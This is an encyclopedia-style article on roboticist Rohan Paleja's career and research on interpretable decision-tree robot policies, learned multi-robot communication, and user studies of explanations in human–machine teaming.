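# Rohan Paleja: career and research on interpretable robot policies and human–machine teams

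## Education, positions, collaborators and honors

Rohan Paleja is a roboticist who studies how people and machines can work together. He has been an assistant professor of computer science at Purdue University in Indiana since fall 2025. Before that he worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center in Massachusetts, and he earned his doctorate in robotics at Georgia Tech in 2023. Most of his papers are about what a robot and a person who share a job need to know about each other, and how they can learn it. The robot needs some model of the person because people do the same job in different ways, and the person needs some idea of what the robot will do next. To help the person, Paleja has usually built the robot's decision rules in a form that people can read. He has also tested whether reading the rules helps people, with mixed results.

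A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. A self-driving car's policy, for example, might use the speeds and positions of nearby cars to choose an acceleration. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward, but someone has to define that reward. *Learning from demonstration* starts from recorded human behavior instead. One version copies the person's choices directly. Another, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward the person seems to be pursuing and then trains a policy on it.

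In *human–machine teaming*, people and autonomous agents work on a shared task as partners. This is more demanding than working with software that only gives advice, such as a program that flags suspicious X-rays, because the agent's actions keep changing the situation the person has to deal with.

### From Rutgers to Purdue

Paleja first trained as a mechanical engineer, earning a bachelor's degree in 2017 and a master's in 2018 from Rutgers University, according to his profile at CERIAS, Purdue's information security center. He then joined Matthew Gombolay's Cognitive Optimization and Relational (CORE) Robotics Lab at Georgia Tech. The earliest paper listed on his homepage, a 2019 workshop paper with Gombolay, already dealt with differences between people. It proposed a way for a robot to detect what kind of partner it has. In tests on recorded games of StarCraft II, the approach beat conventional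 methods by up to 12.8%.

He defended his thesis, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), on 16 August 2023. The committee, as listed in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Rohan R Paleja* (2023), consisted of Gombolay, Harish Ravichandar and Seth Hutchinson from Georgia Tech, Dorsa Sadigh from Stanford and Peter Stone from the University of Texas at Austin. (The CERIAS profile has 2018 for the doctorate and the thesis's approval line has 2020. Both are slips.)

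Five weeks after his defense, Paleja was already at Lincoln Laboratory. Temple University's notice for his guest lecture on 22 September, *Personalized and Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Positive Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), introduced him as a technical staff researcher there, working on ways to help operators understand, program and team with systems based on language and logic. He was in the Artificial Intelligence Technology group and, according to Purdue University's *Rohan Paleja*, worked with the Air Force Experimental Operations Unit and the Army Research Lab.

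Paleja's connection to Lincoln Laboratory predated his job there. Gombolay was on its technical staff between his doctorate and his post at Georgia Tech, according to his Georgia Tech profile, and at Lincoln he adapted his research on "apprenticeship scheduling" for the US Navy. In apprenticeship scheduling, software learns from experts how to assign people and resources to tasks. Paleja worked on the same problem as a student. Lincoln also funded Gombolay's lab early on. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) acknowledged a Lincoln grant, and Paleja listed Lincoln first among his thesis's funders, ahead of Sandia National Laboratories, the Office of Naval Research, Lockheed Martin and Konica Minolta. Reed Jensen co-wrote a 2021 paper with Paleja on explanations in a Minecraft building task and was also a co-author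 on two papers published in 2024 and 2025.

Paleja directs the SCALE (Strategies for Collaboration, Autonomy, Learning, and Exploration) Robotics Lab at Purdue. The lab is young, and he was advertising multiple openings for students ahead of the December 2025 application deadline.

### The Georgia Tech collaborators

Paleja's frequent co-authors from Gombolay's CORE Robotics Lab include Andrew Silva, Yaru Niu and Esmaeil Seraj. Silva worked with him on decision trees, first as models of how human schedulers decide and then as driving policies. Niu, a master's student, contributed equally with Paleja to the driving paper and to MAGIC, a method for robots to learn when to send each other messages. Seraj led the work on HetNet, which extends learned messaging to teams of different kinds of robots. According to the lab's alumni list, Silva went on to the Toyota Research Institute and Seraj to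 Ford.

Letian Chen was Paleja's most frequent collaborator on learning from demonstration. Besides the 2020 paper above, the two developed a method that separates a demonstrator's aims into a shared goal and a personal strategy. A later system, FLAIR (2022), keeps a small library of strategies and blends them to fit each new person, adding a strategy only when no blend fits. On three simulated control tasks, it earned 57% more reward on average than the comparison methods and needed 78% fewer practice episodes to model a demonstration.

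The author lists show a rough division of labor. Chen and Seraj led the papers on demonstrations and on robot teams. Paleja is first author on the papers about readable policies and their effect on people.

### The thesis and its central claim

The thesis defends one claim, that robots with better communication abilities make for better human–robot collaboration. Paleja uses "communication" very broadly. It covers messages between robots, and also what a robot gathers by watching someone work and what a person gathers by reading the robot's policy. Six studies support the claim:

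- MAGIC and HetNet concern teams of robots, with no people involved.
- Personalized Neural Trees infer from recorded decisions how a particular person tends to choose.
- Interpretable Continuous Control Trees are robot policies that a person can read as a decision tree.
- An experiment in Minecraft tests whether seeing an agent's decision tree helps the person building a house with it.
- An experiment in the cooking game Overcooked-AI lets people edit the agent's tree between rounds.

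The link between robot teams and human partners is the weakest part of this structure. In MAGIC and HetNet, robots exchange strings of numbers whose meaning develops during training. Paleja acknowledges that such messages may be unclear to a person unless they correspond to something meaningful, and that the neural networks behind them are hard to interpret. These two studies therefore show that learned communication helps machines coordinate. The part of the claim about people depends mostly on the Minecraft and Overcooked experiments, which measured how well people and machines perform together.

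In *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication in Rapid, Proximate Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), Kin Man Lee, Arjun Krishna, Paleja and others had people play doubles table tennis with a robot partner. When the robot announced aloud that it was going to act, the team played significantly worse (p = .037) and people felt less safe (p = .009), presumably because a spoken warning is one more thing to attend to in a fast game. This result, which comes from outside the thesis, complicates the thesis claim. The claim is limited to *effective* communication, so it allows for the result, but the main task is then to find out which kinds of communication are effective.

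Paleja also defines his terms in the thesis. A model is *interpretable*, or white-box, if a person can understand it by inspection, tracing a decision from input to output, though he allows that what counts as interpretable depends on the domain. *Explainability*, in his strict sense, means building a second model after the fact to account for a black-box model, which is usually a neural network that nobody can follow by looking at it. Because the second model is only an approximation, it can be wrong about how the first one decides, or right in some situations and wrong in others, and the person reading the explanation has no easy way to tell.

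He therefore advises against post hoc explanation in high-stakes settings. He counts working with humans as high-stakes in itself, so his advice, taken literally, would rule out post hoc explanation for nearly every robot he is interested in.

Paleja does not keep to the strict sense of "explainable AI", though. Elsewhere in the thesis he treats interpretable models as a subset of it, and the Minecraft chapter has "Explainable AI" in its title even though the fullest explanation participants saw was a decision tree of the robot's actual policy, which is an interpretable model by his own definition. In his papers, then, "explainable AI" quite often means a readable tree. When an experiment finds that such a tree failed to help somebody, the result is about interpretability and can't be blamed on an unfaithful approximation.

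### Honors and the papers behind them

Two of Paleja's papers won research honors, though neither is about readable policies. The first, led by Chen, was one of four finalists for best paper at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL). CoRL (2020) gave the prize to Annie Xie and colleagues, including Dorsa Sadigh, who later sat on Paleja's thesis committee.

The paper addresses how robots can learn from people who demonstrate a task poorly. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the demonstrator is good at the task, or at least more likely to make good choices than bad ones. Ordinary users often are not that good, and a robot that treats their behavior as ideal will learn their mistakes. Earlier methods addressed this by taking pairs of attempts in which one was presumably worse and training a reward function to match that ranking, using the Luce–Shepard rule. Under that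 rule, the probability of preferring attempt A to attempt B is exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))), where R is the total reward of an attempt. Chen and colleagues argued that the assumptions behind this approach were wrong for the purpose and made the learned rewards brittle. A ranking also shows only which attempt is worse, not by how much.

Their alternative, self-supervised reward regression, goes like this:

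1. Run inverse reinforcement learning on the poor demonstrations, which yields a rough reward function and a rough policy.
2. Add random noise to the policy's actions, a little at first and then more, to produce attempts of steadily falling quality, and score them with the rough reward.
3. Fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the relation between noise and score. The curve evens out errors in the rough reward.
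4. Train a new reward function to predict, for each attempt, the value on the curve.

The method is "self-supervised" because the researchers know how much noise they added, so nobody has to grade the attempts. The new reward function can then be used to score behavior that is better than anything in the demonstrations. Its correlation with the true reward was about 0.95, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work, and policies trained on it scored roughly 200% better than the demonstrations. On a real table-tennis robot, the learned topspin stroke returned the ball 32% faster and with 40% more spin than the user's demonstration.

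A year later, the same three authors pointed out a weakness in the method. Random noise may miss the moments that matter in a task, so adding more noise does not reliably make an attempt worse. Noise also reproduces only some of the ways a person can do a task badly.

The other research honor went to MAGIC (Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication), to which Niu and Paleja contributed equally. *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming* (Niu, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) considers teams of agents that each see only a small part of their surroundings and must learn by reinforcement learning both how to act and what to tell each other. Sending everything to everyone is wasteful, and irrelevant messages can make the receiver's decisions worse.

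MAGIC has two components, a *scheduler* and a *message processor*. At every time step, each agent encodes what it has observed as a message. The scheduler uses all the encoded messages to build a directed graph of which agents send to which others at that step. The message processor then combines the messages that reach each agent, giving more weight to those that seem more relevant, and the agent's policy uses the result to choose an action. A yes-or-no choice, such as whether to send a message, would normally prevent training by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network in small steps. The scheduler uses a differentiable substitute for that choice, so all the parts can learn together from the team's reward.

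The group tested MAGIC on a pursuit task, a traffic junction and simulated football. On average, MAGIC communicated 27.4% more efficiently than the competing methods, where efficiency is the performance gain from communicating divided by the share of possible links in use. According to Niu and colleagues' code page, the paper won the best paper award at a workshop on multi-agent interaction and relational reasoning at the 2021 International Conference on Computer Vision.

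Seraj, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced HetNet in *Learning Efficient Diverse Communication for Cooperative Heterogeneous Teaming*. HetNet is a method for teams whose members differ in what they can sense and do. For example, a team might include scouts that can see a fire and robots that can put it out but have no sensors. HetNet gives each class of robot its own encoder and decoder for short binary messages. It beat the next-best method by 8.1% to 434.7%, depending on the task, while cutting the required bandwidth 200-fold. *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (Seraj, Paleja and colleagues, 2026) extended HetNet to larger teams and noisy channels.

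Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing named Paleja its graduate teaching assistant of the year in 2021. CERIAS lists a 2023 sponsorship award for a workshop on explainable robotics at ICRA, a major robotics conference.

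## Decision trees that model people and control robots

A robot that learns from several people has to tell them apart. Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019) explained why in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, using the example of a self-driving car that learns to overtake by copying human drivers, some of whom pass slow cars on the left and others on the right. A method that fits a single policy to all the drivers may average the two and steer straight into the car ahead, or it may learn the more common habit and treat the other as noise. Their own method, Personalized Neural Trees, appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020.

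The intended application was scheduling. People still plan much of the work in factories and hospitals by hand, using rules of thumb developed over years, and two shifts can run the same ward effectively in very different ways. Such differences also matter in cardiac surgery. Paleja's publication list on the bibliography site csauthors.net, *Rohan R. Paleja*, includes a 2022 study on using machine learning to predict the critical decisions of perfusionists, the specialists who run the heart–lung machine. If two perfusionists would handle the same emergency differently, a model that blends their approaches may predict something that neither would do.

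### One tree for many people

An ordinary decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests. Each *node* compares one feature of the situation, such as a speed, with a threshold, and the result leads left or right to the next node. The path ends at a *leaf*, which holds an action. Such a tree is easy to follow, but like the yes-or-no choices in MAGIC, its tests block gradient descent, because a small change to a threshold usually changes no decision.

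A *differentiable decision tree* replaces each test with a soft one:

y = σ(a(w·x − b))

Here x is the list of features, w gives each feature a weight, b is the threshold and a sets how sharp the test is. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to the range 0 to 1, so y is the probability that the test is true. Every input now goes partly down both branches, and the output is an average over all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. Gradient descent can train this tree, but nobody can read it, because every node mixes all the features and every leaf affects every decision.

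Personalized Neural Trees add an *embedding* for each person, a short list of numbers, ω, that represents how that person makes decisions. The tree takes ω as input along with the features. Everyone shares the same tree, so it can learn from all the data what people have in common (they all respect hard constraints, for example), while ω accounts for their differences. The embeddings start out the same, and training adjusts them together with the tree. For a new person, the software starts from the average embedding and corrects it after each decision it observes, while the tree stays fixed. The method doesn't require anyone to specify in advance how many types of people there are.

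Training could still end with a tree that ignores ω and fits the majority. To prevent this, the researchers add a term that rewards *mutual information* between the embedding and the person's behavior, τ:

G(ω; τ) = H(ω) − H(ω | τ)

H measures uncertainty, so G is how much seeing the behavior reduces uncertainty about the embedding. Calculating G exactly would require the true probability of each embedding given the behavior, which is not available. The researchers instead train a second tree to recover ω from the situation and the predicted action, and how well it does this gives a lower bound on G. In practice, the term reduces to the squared error between the real embedding and the recovered one. If the first tree did not use ω, its actions would contain no information about ω, and this error would stay high.

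Expert demonstrations are scarce, so the method also learns from the tasks a scheduler passes over. Each rejected task adds two examples to the training data, both containing ω and the general context. One also has the features of the chosen task minus those of the rejected task and is labeled 1, while the other has the reverse subtraction and is labeled 0. One choice among 20 tasks therefore yields 38 examples. To predict a choice, the software compares every task with every other, adds up the results for each task, and picks the one with the highest total. Gombolay had already found such counterfactual pairs critical for learning to schedule, and this method was new in including the person in them.

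After training, the software converts the soft tree to an ordinary one. Each node also has a set of selector weights, set during training, that measure how much each feature's test matters there. The software keeps the test with the highest weight, makes the sigmoid infinitely steep so that the outcome is simply true or false, and reduces each leaf to its most likely action. It still needs the soft tree to work out a new person's embedding.

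### How well the trees predicted people

Paleja and colleagues measured how often the method predicted a decision correctly in three settings:

| Setting | Soft tree | After conversion | Best comparison method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 95.30% | 96.13% | 56.06% |
| Scheduling | 96.13% | 99.66% | 52.35% |
| Taxi | 88.22% | 77.73% | 76.70% |

(The first figure is the one in the paper's text. Its results table has 97.30%.)

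In the synthetic setting, two types of simulated people apply opposite rules to the same number, and a method that cannot distinguish the types does little better than a coin flip. The scheduling problem has two workers and 20 tasks, with deadlines, waiting times and travel. The simulated schedulers weigh a task's deadline, distance and index number differently, so the variety of schedulers is unlimited. Two of the comparison methods got 5% accuracy on this problem, the same as picking one of the 20 tasks at random. InfoGAIL, a method designed to discover different styles in demonstrations, got 25.72%, but it normally trains in a simulator and the researchers ran a version without one, so the comparison is a little unfair.

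The taxi setting is the only one of the three based on human decisions. A driver can go to the city, where there is always a passenger but traffic may take up to an hour, or to the village, where there is no traffic but the wait for a passenger may be just as long. The researchers collected 98 policies from people, dropped 28 that failed to complete the job, and generated the driving data from the other 70. These policies were decision trees, which probably suits a learner with a tree structure.

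Conversion to a readable tree lowered the score by more than ten percentage points here, leaving the tree only about one point ahead of the best comparison method. An ordinary tree trained from scratch on the same data, with the learned embeddings added, avoided this drop and reached 87.85%. But the same approach reached only 53.66% in the synthetic setting and 32.85% in scheduling, so neither way of producing a readable tree worked in every setting.

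The researchers also asked university students to work out the output of small trees and small neural networks by hand. The students were more accurate (p < .01) and faster (p < .01) with the trees, and rated them as more interpretable (p < .05). The main text lists 20 participants, and the supplement lists 35 responses. The difference in speed was not significant against one of the other types of network in the supplement (p = .37). Working out a neural network's output by hand is very tedious, so it is fairly easy for a tree to do better on this test.

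The method also raises a privacy problem, because inferring how someone makes decisions might reveal traits that reflect badly on them. Paleja and his co-authors recommend getting consent before using anyone's data.

### Why conversion can change what a tree does

The loss in the taxi setting is one case of a general problem. For example, a single soft node might have a = 1, weights w = (0.3, −2.0, 0.5) and threshold b = −1, and receive the input x = (2.0, 0.8, 0.4).

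- **Soft node:** w·x = 0.6 − 1.6 + 0.2 = −0.8. Subtracting b gives 0.2, and σ(0.2) is about 0.55, so the test leans true.
- **Converted node:** Feature two has the largest weight, ignoring signs, so it is the only one to survive. Its contribution is −1.6. Subtracting b gives −0.6, and σ(−0.6) is about 0.35, which rounds to false.

The new rule, "feature two is below 0.5", is easy to read, but it makes the robot take the opposite branch from the one the soft node favored. The two discarded features had small weights, but together they added 0.8, enough to change the result. In a robot, such errors can also build up, because each action changes the situation in which the robot chooses the next one.

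Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) avoid the problem by using the readable form of the tree throughout training. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) introduced them at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the work with highway simulations, a verification argument and a user study. Engineers from Ford co-authored this longer version, and the company helped fund it.

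ICCTs are robot policies that learn by reinforcement learning rather than by imitating people, as Personalized Neural Trees do. Most earlier researchers who wanted a readable policy trained a neural network first, then fitted a tree to its behavior. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers papers up to 2024, lists 17 works that fit a tree to an existing policy and 10 that learn a tree directly, including the 2022 ICCT paper.

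### Training a tree in its readable form

Whenever an ICCT chooses an action, the software makes each node crisp in two steps:

1. It keeps only the feature with the largest weight. A softmax function first turns the sizes of the weights into shares that add up to one, which in the example above are 0.13, 0.71 and 0.16. The software replaces these with 0, 1 and 0 and multiplies the weights by them.
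2. It rounds the outcome. If a(w·x − b) is above zero with the one remaining feature, the test is true, and otherwise it is false.

This brings back the original difficulty, since rounding leaves no useful gradient. The solution is the *straight-through* trick, which computes each rounded value as

h = hard + soft − stop(soft)

"Hard" is the rounded value, "soft" is the value before rounding, and stop() makes training treat a number as a constant. The two soft terms cancel, so the robot always acts on the hard value, but the gradient comes only from the soft term outside stop(). The weights of features one and three therefore keep receiving updates even though they had no effect on the action, and either can eventually overtake feature two. The crisp tree's true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so this method uses a substitute, which worked well in the experiments. A common alternative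 that adds random noise to the choice did much worse. In a lane-keeping task, it lowered the average score of one version of the tree from 458.5 to −560.6.

ICCTs also need different leaves, because one fixed action per leaf is enough to choose the next task but not to decide how far to steer a car. Each ICCT leaf holds a small linear formula, and the designer sets how many features it may use. Paleja and colleagues give an example from Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a policy has to land a simulated spacecraft. One path through the tree is roughly: if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 m/s and the angular velocity is above zero, set the main engine to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2, and the side engine to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5.

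### Results in six simulated tasks

The researchers tested ICCTs on balancing a pole, on Lunar Lander and on four driving tasks. In three of the driving tasks, a car must smooth the traffic around it on a one-lane ring, a multi-lane ring or a figure-8 track. The table gives average rewards for ICCTs with two features per leaf, for the best ordinary neural network, and for a soft tree before and after conversion.

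| Task | ICCT, two features per leaf | Best neural network | Soft tree | Soft tree after conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1000.0 | 1000.0 | 1000.0 | 5.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 258.4 | 298.5 | 226.4 | −451.6 |
| Lane-Keeping | 458.5 | 478.2 | 464.7 | −43,526.0 |
| Single-Lane Ring | 121.9 | 121.8 | 120.9 | 68.1 |
| Multi-Lane Ring | 1280.4 | 1239.5 | 1248.0 | 664.5 |
| Figure-8 | 1088.6 | 1104.3 | 1033.2 | 322.9 |

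The last two columns are the best evidence for the method. In every task, a soft tree that had learned to perform well did badly after the researchers converted it. On the pendulum, its score fell from perfect to almost nothing.

The paper's headline claim is that ICCTs matched or beat neural networks by up to 33% with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, but both figures depend on which networks are compared. The 33% comes from the multi-lane ring alone and is the margin over the average of three networks, one of which did very poorly. The best of the three was only about 3% behind the tree. The 300 to 600 times refers to the largest network, which had about 83,000 parameters. The best network had 3,266, about 16 times as many as the tree in the table. The scores show that a very small tree could drive about as well as the networks people ordinarily used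 for such tasks in 2022, but not how it compares with current methods.

In some tasks, more readable trees performed worse. In Lunar Lander, where a score above 200 counts as success, trees with one feature per leaf averaged 190.1. Trees with all eight features in every leaf scored 300.5, slightly above the best network, but each of their leaves is a long formula.

The older approach of fitting a tree to a network also did well on the figure-8 track. When the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly corrects the imitating tree, the tree beat every other method with a score of 1113.8. Such a tree is fully readable if it drives the car itself, but it requires training a good network first.

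### Highways, robots and verification

For the 2023 version, the team built simulations of two real highways, I-94 in Michigan and I-280 in California. On I-94, the best ICCT had four leaves and 49 parameters. It scored slightly higher than the best network and made no unsafe lane changes in ten runs, while the largest network had one collision and two episodes of hard braking. But a four-leaf tree with only one feature per leaf, which a person could also inspect for faults, attempted 30 unsafe lane changes, more than any of the networks.

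In a modest physical test, an ICCT controlled one of 14 small robot cars on a figure-8 track at the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely, while a display highlighted the active path through the tree. The test showed that the policy could run on real robots and that people could watch its decisions as they happened.

The verification argument is more important for safety. Each test in an ICCT compares one feature with one threshold, so every leaf covers a box of possible inputs, with each feature between two limits. One pass through the tree finds all the boxes. Within a box, a linear formula takes its highest and lowest values at the corners, so the range of possible outputs is easy to calculate. An engineer could use this range to check that a car never accelerates by more than 5 m/s² when a person is within five meters. The work grows in proportion to the number of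 nodes times the number of features. For neural networks, the equivalent problem is NP-complete at best, so large cases quickly become impractical.

This analysis is on paper and covers only the policy's outputs. It can't establish that the sensors measured the distance correctly or that the car will stop in time.

In the user study, 34 people worked out the outputs of driving policies by hand. They were more accurate with an ICCT than with a neural network (p < .05), and they were faster and found the tree more interpretable (both p < .001). A version of the tree written as paragraphs did about as well as the diagram. Practice did not help, and accuracy was highest on the first attempt, perhaps because people got tired. A picture of the traffic did not make the models significantly easier to interpret.

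As in the earlier study, the participants had the model in front of them and no other task. Paleja used games to examine separately whether a tree helps someone who is busy working alongside the robot.

### Large trees and meaningless inputs

Paleja and colleagues prove that ICCTs can approximate any continuous function if the tree is large enough, but a tree that large may be useless to a reader. The two-feature tree for the multi-lane ring has 16 leaves and 205 parameters, which is small for a driving policy but already a lot to take in. The researchers acknowledge that harder tasks may need trees too big for ordinary users. Experts could still verify these trees and read them one part at a time. The researchers also say it is unclear how tree depth and the number of features per leaf affect interpretability, so designers have no firm rule for setting either.

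A short tree can also be unreadable if its features mean nothing to people. The simulators supply quantities that already have names, such as the speed of the car ahead, but a robot with a camera starts from pixels. A rule that tests whether pixel 4,012 is brighter than 0.3 is formally as traceable as a rule about speed, but a person can't tell what it means. Somebody has to supply features that people recognize. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models*, a March 2025 paper, Paleja and his co-authors worked on automating this step with vision-language models, which are trained on images together with text.

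Language models can also write the tree itself. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built an agent for the cooking game Overcooked-AI from two trees. One predicts what the partner will do next, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's action. The agent combines two jobs that Paleja gave to separate systems, although the Sun Yat-sen University team doesn't use his training method. A language model drafts both trees as rules in words, then converts them to code. After the agent plays a round, the model receives a written record of it, identifies a branch that caused a problem and proposes a revision. The system keeps the new version if it scores at least as well as the old one.

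The finished agent plays without consulting the language model. It made decisions with 97.1% less delay than agents that query a model as they play, and a complete run needed 77.7% fewer queries. The researchers tested it on *zero-shot coordination*, working well with a partner never met in training. Its average reward was 35.4% above the average of the comparison methods, which again included some weak competitors. It came first in eight of ten combinations of kitchen and player position, where it led the runner-up by about 4% to 9%. With human partners, it had the highest average reward in all five kitchens. A version with no partner prediction did worse, which supports Paleja's premise that a robot benefits from a model of the person it works with.

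The rules in these trees concern onions, pots and what the partner is about to do, so a person can read them without learning what the features stand for. Much of that clarity comes from human design. A fixed scheme turns the state of the game into named fields, and Zhang and colleagues defined by hand the possible actions and the program that translates each one into movements. They name this manual work as a limitation and have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

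## Experiments on whether explanations and editable policies help human teammates

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used the building game Minecraft to test whether explanations help a busy teammate. Their paper appeared at NeurIPS 2021 as *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. "Ad hoc" means the partners have never worked together before.

### Building a house in Minecraft

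In the game, a person and an agent have to build a four-level house from 89 pieces as quickly as possible. The agent can chop wood, mine stone and craft tools and planks, and it puts what it can spare in a shared chest. Only the person can build. The two can't talk, but a window on the person's screen shows what the agent sees.

The agent runs on two decision trees with four leaves each. The first infers what the person is doing. The second uses that inference and facts such as how much wood is in the chest to choose the agent's next job. The researchers wrote both trees by hand, with a new version of the second tree for each of five phases of the build. They tuned the trees in a pilot with 30 people to make the agent helpful.

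They compared three displays: no explanation, a status line such as "Chop Birch Wood", and the decision trees with the active path highlighted.

Their first study measured *situational awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening, why, and what will happen next. It has three levels:

- **Perception** is knowing the current state of things. A typical question was how many pieces of wood the chest held.
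- **Comprehension** is understanding how the agent is deciding. For example, does it consider whether it has a pickaxe?
- **Projection** is predicting what the agent will do. One question asked what the person could do to get the agent to chop wood when the chest already held ten pieces.

The standard way to measure this is to stop the game, blank the screen and ask questions. Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play with each display, and the researchers interrupted them every two minutes.

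The displays did not significantly affect perception, presumably because everyone could see the agent's view of the game. They clearly affected comprehension (χ²(2) = 34.2, p < .001). The status line beat no explanation (p < .05), and the tree beat both no explanation (p < .001) and the status line (p < .05). Only the tree improved projection over no explanation (p < .05; overall F(2, 94) = 4.01, p < .05).

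The questions suit the tree very well because it directly shows which facts the agent considers and what leads to each action. The result shows that people can read a four-leaf tree and remember it after the screen goes blank. However, the participants were only watching and did not have to build a house themselves.

### Who built faster

In the second study, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house once alone and then three times with the agent, with a different display each time. The researchers told them that the three agents were different, although all three ran the same program. Half the participants could see explanations of both trees, and the other half could see explanations only of the tree that chose the agent's jobs.

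The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided the participants into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices". They chose this split after seeing the data, but the solo build came before any explanation, so the explanations can't have affected the grouping.

| Display | Comprehension and projection, while watching | Novices' building time | Experts' building time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
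| Status line | Better comprehension | Faster than with no explanation (p < .05) | Slower with explanations, both kinds pooled (p < .05) |
| Decision tree | Better comprehension and projection | No gain over no explanation; slower than with the status line (p < .05) | As above |

The tree gave watchers the best understanding, but it did not speed up either group of builders. Experts also took longer when they could see explanations of both trees than when they could see only one (F(1, 15) = 5.27, p < .05). Paleja and colleagues suggest that the agent already behaved much as an experienced player would expect, so experts spent time reading the explanations but learned little from them.

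The abstract also describes novices as "susceptible to cognitive overhead", an inference from the building times. Participants filled in a standard workload questionnaire after each build, and their scores did not differ significantly between the displays. Extra mental load is still a plausible reason why builds took longer with the tree than with the status line, but nobody measured it directly.

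The evidence is also fairly thin. The novice result depends on 13 people, and the experts' slowdown (t(33) = 2.09) only just reaches significance. The researchers reasonably left the awareness questions out of the second study because interruptions would have disrupted the building task, but this meant that no participant provided both measurements. We therefore don't know whether the builders who saw the tree understood the agent better.

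Experts and novices together still rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent, closer to them and a better working partner than the agent with no explanation. An evaluation based only on questionnaires would therefore have favored the tree.

In his thesis, Paleja concludes that decision trees may be the wrong way to communicate during a task. He suggests that a robot should explain less when its partner is busy or when the robot is behaving as expected, and more when the partner is idle.

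### A test with a learned agent

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) object in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* that the Minecraft results may not apply to the agents researchers now build. The agent's policy was hand-written, so the study avoided the problem of explaining learned behavior. The game was custom-made, and the agent was an assistant that fetched materials and had fewer abilities than the person. Paleja and his co-authors had acknowledged the unequal abilities as a limitation and regarded the hand-written trees as stand-ins for trees that a machine could learn.

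Fernandes and Sardinha ran their own test in Overcooked-AI, the usual benchmark for this kind of research. Two players in a shared kitchen put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it in a dish, and both receive the same score. The agent, trained with reinforcement learning, had one part that picked a subtask, such as getting an onion, and another that carried out the movements. Its explanations announced the current subtask, so they resembled the Minecraft status line rather than the tree.

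Of the 38 participants, 14 got no explanations, 14 saw them as text and 10 heard them spoken. Each played four 80-second rounds. The average score was 125 without explanations and 114 with them (p = .136), and scores rose by 4.6 points per round without explanations and 9.3 with them (p = .087). Neither difference was significant. Together, the figures imply that the groups with explanations started about 18 points behind and had almost caught up by the last round, which makes their faster improvement less encouraging.

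With this many people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was large, at least 0.86 standard deviations. The observed difference in score was about 0.5 standard deviations. A rough 95% interval based on the reported statistics runs from a loss of 25 points to a gain of about 4, so a big benefit to the average score looks unlikely for players like these, but a moderate loss is quite possible.

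The null result provides little evidence about novices, because the participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. In Minecraft, only novices built faster with a status line. The null result also has no bearing on decision trees. The experiment was a weak test even of text announcements, because several participants didn't notice the text until the later rounds.

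Speech had a clearer, negative effect. On a seven-point scale, people who heard the announcements rated their bond with the agent at 3.23, compared with 4.26 for text and 4.65 for no explanation (F(2, 35) = 6.98, p = .003). Fernandes and Sardinha attribute this to the agent choosing its subtask afresh at every time step, ten times a second, so that it may announce one thing and then do another. This mismatch is easier to miss in a line of text than in speech. The quality of the synthetic voice, which varied between browsers, might also have put people off.

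If their account is right, the objection about hand-written agents matters a good deal. The Minecraft agent finished each job before choosing the next, so its status line stayed true until the job was done, but a learned agent's status line might not.

### Agents that work around their partners

Paleja had also moved to Overcooked-AI by then. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) began *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* by arguing that the agents other researchers had trained for the game did not really collaborate.

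One kitchen is a ring around a central counter, and the efficient plan is to pass ingredients across the counter. When a person tried this with a publicly available agent, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time and the team scored 0. When the person instead circled the kitchen as the agent did, with each fetching their own ingredients, the team scored 40. This is one demonstration with one agent, but it illustrates the problem well.

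The researchers also designed a kitchen called Optional Collaboration, where soups that mix onions and tomatoes earn more than soups with one ingredient, and mixing is easier if the players share ingredients. Two agents following simple scripts scored 306 when they worked separately and 408 when they shared ingredients. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play, a leading method at the time, averaged 295 with its training partner, about the same as the pair that worked separately.

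Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with many simulated partners of different skill levels so that it can work with unfamiliar ones. This agent trained with 96 partners, roughly a third of which acted at random. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the random partners taught the agent to work alone, since waiting for one to hand over an onion would earn no reward.

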